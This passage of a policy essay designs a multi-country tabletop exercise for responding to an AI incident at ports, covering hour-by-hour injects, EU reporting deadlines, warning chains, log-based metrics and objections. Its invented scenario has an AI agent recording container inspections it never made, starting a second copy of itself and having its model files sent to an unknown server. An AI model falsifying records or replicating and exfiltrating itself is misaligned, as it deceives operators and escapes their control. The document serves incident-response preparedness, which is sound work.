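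The evidence should stay incomplete throughout. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks. Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In the tampered version, the unknown device could belong to an engineer on holiday. Players have to act on a probable cause because the exercise will end before they get a confirmed one.

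### The injects, hour by hour

Play starts at 16:00 on a Friday, when many offices are about to close for the weekend.

| Time | Who receives it | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 16:00 | Port in B | Customs officers find 40 sealed containers that the agent has recorded as inspected | Stop using the agent? Report to the CSIRT without any sign of a break-in? |
| 17:00 | Cloud provider | The agent's account is sending data to an unfamiliar server | Suspend the account, or ask the developer first? |
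| 18:00 | Port in C | A shipping line complains that the agent logged an inspection while the container was still at sea | Correct one record, or look for more? |
| 19:00 | CSIRT in B | Photos of the sealed containers appear online | Warn other countries before knowing the cause? |
| 21:00 | Developer | Its logs show the evidence for one version or the other | Whom to tell, and what to hold back? |
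| 22:00 | Developer and cloud provider | A second copy of the agent starts running | Watch it for an hour to learn more, or stop it now? |
| 23:00 | The three officials | Staff can inspect only 15% of containers by hand, and 30 ships will be waiting by Sunday | Order all three ports to stop using the agent? |
| Sat 01:00 | Official in C and cloud provider | A's official asks them to close the agent's account, which also schedules deliveries for hospitals in a fourth country | Does C have the power, and will it act on a foreign request? |
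| 04:00 | Ports and developer | The remedy that the players chose works or fails | Try another, or keep the agent off? |
| 08:00 | All press officers | A news site blames a foreign government | Deny it, stay silent or agree on a joint statement? |
| 11:00 | Developer | Its logs show that the model's files have gone to the unfamiliar server | Warn countries that don't use the agent? |
| 16:00 | All teams | Play ends | What goes into the first legal report? |

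Only the developer can see who else uses the agent, who logged in, whether the model file has changed, and what the agent did step by step. The other teams get this information only if they ask and the developer's lawyers agree to release it. Real lawyers should take part, since their hesitation is part of what the exercise measures.

The controllers adapt the injects to what the players do, as the French project did. If the developer's staff search their logs at 18:00, they get the evidence then. If nobody has contacted the developer by 21:00, the controllers deliver the evidence anyway and record that they had to.

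At the 22:00 inject, stopping the second copy limits the damage but may destroy the best evidence of the cause. Brennen lists the choice between watching and stopping an AI system, along with the safekeeping of evidence, among the topics that a response policy should settle in advance. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, will forbid a provider to alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation until it has told the authorities. A developer that restores a clean copy at 22:05 without calling anyone may protect the ports but hinder the investigation.

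The teams also have different tools, and the exercise should make them find this out. Gekker and colleagues distinguish between AI providers, which can take steps such as revoking access, restricting what an agent may do or returning to an earlier version, and organisations using the AI, which can mostly only disconnect it. The port in B can protect itself in a minute but can help the port in C only by passing on a warning.

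At 11:00 on Saturday the copied files have not yet harmed anyone, so a team that waits for harm will do nothing. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify escalating early: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The incident clearly meets the first and third. Whether it meets the second depends on what else the model can do, which only the developer can judge.

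### The legal deadlines and the length of the chain

Assume that the developer built the agent on one of the most capable general-purpose models and has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Duty | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Port's early warning under NIS2 (24 hours) | Fri 16:00, when the port in B finds the containers | Sat 16:00 |
| Developer's report on disrupted infrastructure (2 days) | Fri 21:00, when it sees its own logs | Sun 21:00 |
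| Port's fuller notice under NIS2 (72 hours) | Fri 16:00 | Mon 16:00 |
| Developer's report on stolen model files (5 days) | Sat 11:00 | Thu 11:00 |

The two-day deadline may not apply. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the code by the law firm act legal, the deadline covers serious and irreversible disruption, or a reasonable suspicion of it. The developer's lawyers could argue that the disruption is reversible because the ports can correct false records. The company might then have 15 days to report, or no duty to report at all.

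The first legal deadline falls when the exercise ends, so organisers should treat the legal deadlines as a minimum and set their own targets in hours.

Players should also practise sending an incomplete report. Article 73 allows this for the first report, and act legal explains that under the code a provider reports what it knows and records what is missing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that under the same code, developers send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, so they have time to fill in the gaps.

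Suppose the port in B bought the agent through a reseller that is closed for the weekend. The port then has no number for the developer, and the CSIRT in B doesn't know that a port in C uses the same agent. The official route to C runs through four organisations:

| Organisation | What happens before the message moves on | Hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port in B | Staff rule out a clerical error and a manager approves a report | 5 | 5 |
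| CSIRT in B | Analysts check the report and work out where the developer is based | 4 | 9 |
| CSIRT in A | Lawyers decide what it may share, and staff find a contact at the developer | 5 | 14 |
| Developer | Staff identify other customers, and lawyers approve a warning | 6 | 20 |

None of these delays looks unreasonable, yet the port in C does not get its warning until noon on Saturday. If the port in B took the full 24 hours that NIS2 allows, the total delay would be 39 hours, and the warning would arrive at 07:00 on Sunday.

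It would be quicker for the CSIRT in B to ask every other CSIRT in the EU at 21:00 on Friday, before checking anything itself, whether ports in their countries are seeing false inspection records. If sending the question takes an hour and phoning the ports in C takes two more, the port in C hears by midnight, 12 hours sooner. This would cause some false alarms, but that seems acceptable when the message is only a question.

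These estimates assume that somebody answers at every step. PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, tests the contact points that its 35 member states keep for health emergencies. In December 2024, 24 of them answered an email within an hour and 32 within a day. If the four recipients in the chain answered at the same rates, independently of one another, all four would answer within an hour of being contacted only about 22% of the time, and within a day about 70% of the time. These contact points have had regular tests since 2007, so an untested chain that includes a software company would probably do worse.

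### Measures that don't depend on what players say

Organisers can still survey players on whether they found the day useful, but they should base the results on four measures drawn from logs, with targets set before play.

The exercise would measure how long a team takes to reach the right foreign counterpart, from the moment it has a reason to call another country until a person there with authority to act replies. An automatic receipt wouldn't count. A reasonable first target is one hour, which about two thirds of PAHO's members managed by email. In Cyber Europe 2026, ENISA gave players an address book and asked them to contact only the teams in it. This keeps simulated alarms from reaching outsiders, but players don't practise finding the right number. In the redesigned exercise, the controllers would keep the address book, warn the people in it that calls may come, and let players use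 their own lists.

**Time to an agreed description** is measured with a short form that each team fills in every three hours without seeing the others' answers. The form asks which system is involved, which places are affected, what the system is doing, when it started, and what the likely cause is. Timing ends when the three CSIRTs and the developer give compatible answers to the first four questions. "Unknown" is an acceptable cause, and a confident wrong answer counts as an error. The questions have to be factual because people disagree about how to classify looser text. When three coders sorted exercise emails by the kind of thinking the emails required, Borchers found only moderate to substantial agreement.

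**Share of injects acted on.** Each inject has an expected action and a time limit, and the score counts only actions that players took without a prompt. With 11 injects before play ends, a score of seven is too coarse to rank countries, but the list of the four misses is useful. Software can do most of the recording. Borchers used a platform that logged every email and action of 23 student teams in cyber tabletops, and a model based on those logs could tell a completed task from a missed one about 80% of the time. The teams were students in 90-minute sessions, so the result doesn't show that logs can predict a response to a real attack. In a fifth of cases the students had sent no email, mostly on simple tasks such as blocking an address, so the software should record actions as well as messages.

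**Decisions blocked for lack of evidence.** Whenever a team postpones a decision, an observer notes what it is waiting for and for how long. If the official in C waits from 01:00 to 06:00 for proof that the agent is dangerous, the observer records five blocked hours. Afterwards the controllers, who know all the facts, sort the delays by cause. If the evidence did not exist, C needs a rule for acting without it. If the developer had the evidence and refused to share it, the problem is one for lawyers. If nobody asked for it, adding a line to a checklist may be enough.

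### Owners, deadlines and a replay

The organisers should turn the misses into a list within a week. Each entry needs one named owner, a deputy in case the owner changes jobs, a date, and a test that can fail. Likely findings might look like this:

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port in B waited because it saw no break-in | Its head of security | 30 days | A new duty officer gets the same inject and reports it within an hour |
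| The CSIRT in A had no night number for the developer | The developer's head of incident response | 14 days | An unannounced call at 02:00 |
| C's official could not find a legal power to close the account | The ministry's chief lawyer | 90 days for an interim procedure | The 01:00 inject again, with a different official |
| Teams described the event in incompatible ways | The duty manager at A's CSIRT | 60 days | Two countries fill in the form on a new incident |

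Addressing the third finding may require a new law, which will take more than 90 days. An interim procedure could still settle whom A should ask and what the cloud provider would do voluntarily.

Most of the replays take an hour or two. Organisers should run each one at its deadline and again about six months later, because early improvement can fade. In the randomised trial *Rapid cycle deliberate practice versus postsimulation debriefing in pediatric cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, one group practised in short cycles with immediate feedback. It cut its average time to start chest compressions from 36 seconds to 23, but five to six weeks later the average was back to 34. A second group, given an ordinary debriefing after the simulation, improved by about as much and also lost most of the gain, though its decline could have been due to chance.

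*Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice in Healthcare Simulation* (Ng, Primiani and Orchanian-Cheff, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of the same technique and similarly found that it improves performance immediately, but that it isn't clear that it beats traditional simulation. So the case for replaying a failed step doesn't depend on any special method. A corrected phone number should also last longer than a physical skill like chest compressions. The six-month check matters most for steps that depend on judgement, such as whether a duty officer reports an incident that doesn't look like a break-in.

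### Existing cyber exercises or separate AI exercises

Organisers could put these injects into exercises that already exist or build a new exercise around them.

The best argument for using existing exercises is that responders have to recognise a real AI incident themselves. The duty officer sees odd records on a Friday afternoon, among other problems. Players in an exercise with "AI" in its title already know the diagnosis, so hiding an AI inject in an ordinary cyber exercise is a better test of whether anyone would work it out. Existing exercises also have budgets, players and working mailing lists. ENISA scheduled three communication checks in the month before Cyber Europe 2026. Yearly drills, such as those in the Asia-Pacific region, could take an extra inject in 2027.

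Governments may also find it easier to agree to. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces how UN member states set up a global directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. Early proposals for exercises won little support, but they did better once states presented them as ways to make the directory work.

The US agency CISA has already included AI in a cyber exercise. In its June 2024 tabletop, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, attackers tricked an employee into downloading a malicious AI model. That scenario suits a cyber exercise, but if an AI agent were acting on its own, cyber players would probably treat it as malware for the whole exercise. A big cyber exercise is also unlikely to stop for three hours while lawyers argue over who may close a cloud account.

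A separate exercise can give that argument as much time as it needs. It can put the developer and the cloud provider at the centre, run two versions side by side, and change the scenario a few weeks before it starts if the technology has changed. It can also leave out the attacker. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. Those cases predate today's agents, so the percentage is a poor guide to the next incident, but it is still a good reason to rehearse accidents as well as attacks.

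However, separate exercises tend to attract AI specialists, who are not the people on duty at a port on a Friday evening. They can also be slow to arrange. The planning formula in the EU handbook gives 6 + (1 × 4 × 4) / 2, or 14 months, for one day of play with complexity and stakeholders each scored 4 and experience scored 2.

Nuclear emergency planners use both approaches, in stages. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, runs three levels of exercises called ConvEx. The first checks that countries answer an alert within a set time at any hour. The second tests how they exchange information and arrange help. The third is a full simulation held every three to five years. According to the IAEA (2025), the latest one lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries responding to a simulated accident at a Romanian power plant.

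Rehearsals for AI incidents could follow the same order. Most governments should start with their existing cyber drills and add a call to a foreign counterpart about a misbehaving AI system, because better decisions are of little use if the warning doesn't arrive. The three-country exercise is worth its cost mainly for governments that host a leading developer or a large cloud provider, and for neighbours that depend on them. Once organisers have found the faults in its injects, the big cyber exercises could reuse the ones that worked.

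### Objections

The exercise uses real phone numbers and legal powers but an invented model and invented logs, so developers and security agencies don't have to discuss real weaknesses in front of three governments. If a player refuses to share even an invented log, the observer records the reason, and the organisers learn which law or policy would block a real one. The invented logs may contain details that the developer's real systems would never have recorded. The developer could check for this privately beforehand and tell the organisers only whether the logs are realistic.

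Companies have their own reasons to stay away. Gekker and colleagues name competition law, liability and contracts as barriers to sharing information about incidents, and suggest "safe-harbor" rules to protect companies that share in good faith. An exercise needs a similar written promise that regulators won't use a player's mistakes as evidence, although any real fault the exercise reveals must still be fixed. Some companies will come without much persuasion, since the 2024 CISA tabletop drew more than 50 participants from companies and government agencies, but CISA, unlike the AI Office, does not regulate AI developers. Where a promise isn't enough, a customer such as a port could make taking part in one exercise a year a condition of its contract. If the developer still refuses, controllers can play its part, but the public findings should then state that nobody has tested whether the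 company can be reached during an incident.

Governments can also be reluctant to include companies. Dominioni reports that states including China and the United States were cautious about proposals to add private-sector contacts to the UN's arrangements. An AI warning system with only government contacts would leave out the company that holds the logs.

The UN directory is also the best evidence on whether rivals can rehearse together. China, Russia, the United States and Ukraine all took part in the talks that produced it. By its launch in May 2024, 92 states had named a contact. The UN sent its first test message a few weeks later, asking for a reply within 24 hours, and held a first simulation in March 2025. The states later agreed to hold tests and simulations regularly, but they did not agree on a standard message template, and some opposed even drafting a shared glossary. Rivals apparently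 will practise answering each other but are not yet ready to describe an incident in the same words. That suggests inviting them to a contact test and sharing the developer's logs only among countries that trust each other. A 24-hour deadline would also be far too slow for this exercise, which would be over by then.

A more serious worry is that a good result will make officials complacent. Players in large exercises usually feel better prepared afterwards, and a minister could quote a score of ten out of 11 for years. The organisers can limit this by publishing the misses instead of a grade and putting an expiry date on each result. People can check a claim like "The night number worked in March", and it plainly goes out of date. Unannounced calls between exercises also help. The risk remains, because a team that has handled two versions well may still expect the third to resemble them.

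The exercise could also rehearse the wrong emergency, as the UK did with influenza. Running two versions with different causes gives some protection, as does practising steps that matter whatever the cause, such as reaching a foreign counterpart. Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria by changing the details of each incident until the result changed, and organisers could do the same with the scenario. For example, the developer might have gone bankrupt, or the files copied on Saturday morning might already be running on computers in ten countries. In the second case, the developer could no longer switch the system off, so most of the decisions that the exercise was built to test would not arise. A team of outsiders should look for such changes before each run, and the organisers should include at least one of them the next time.
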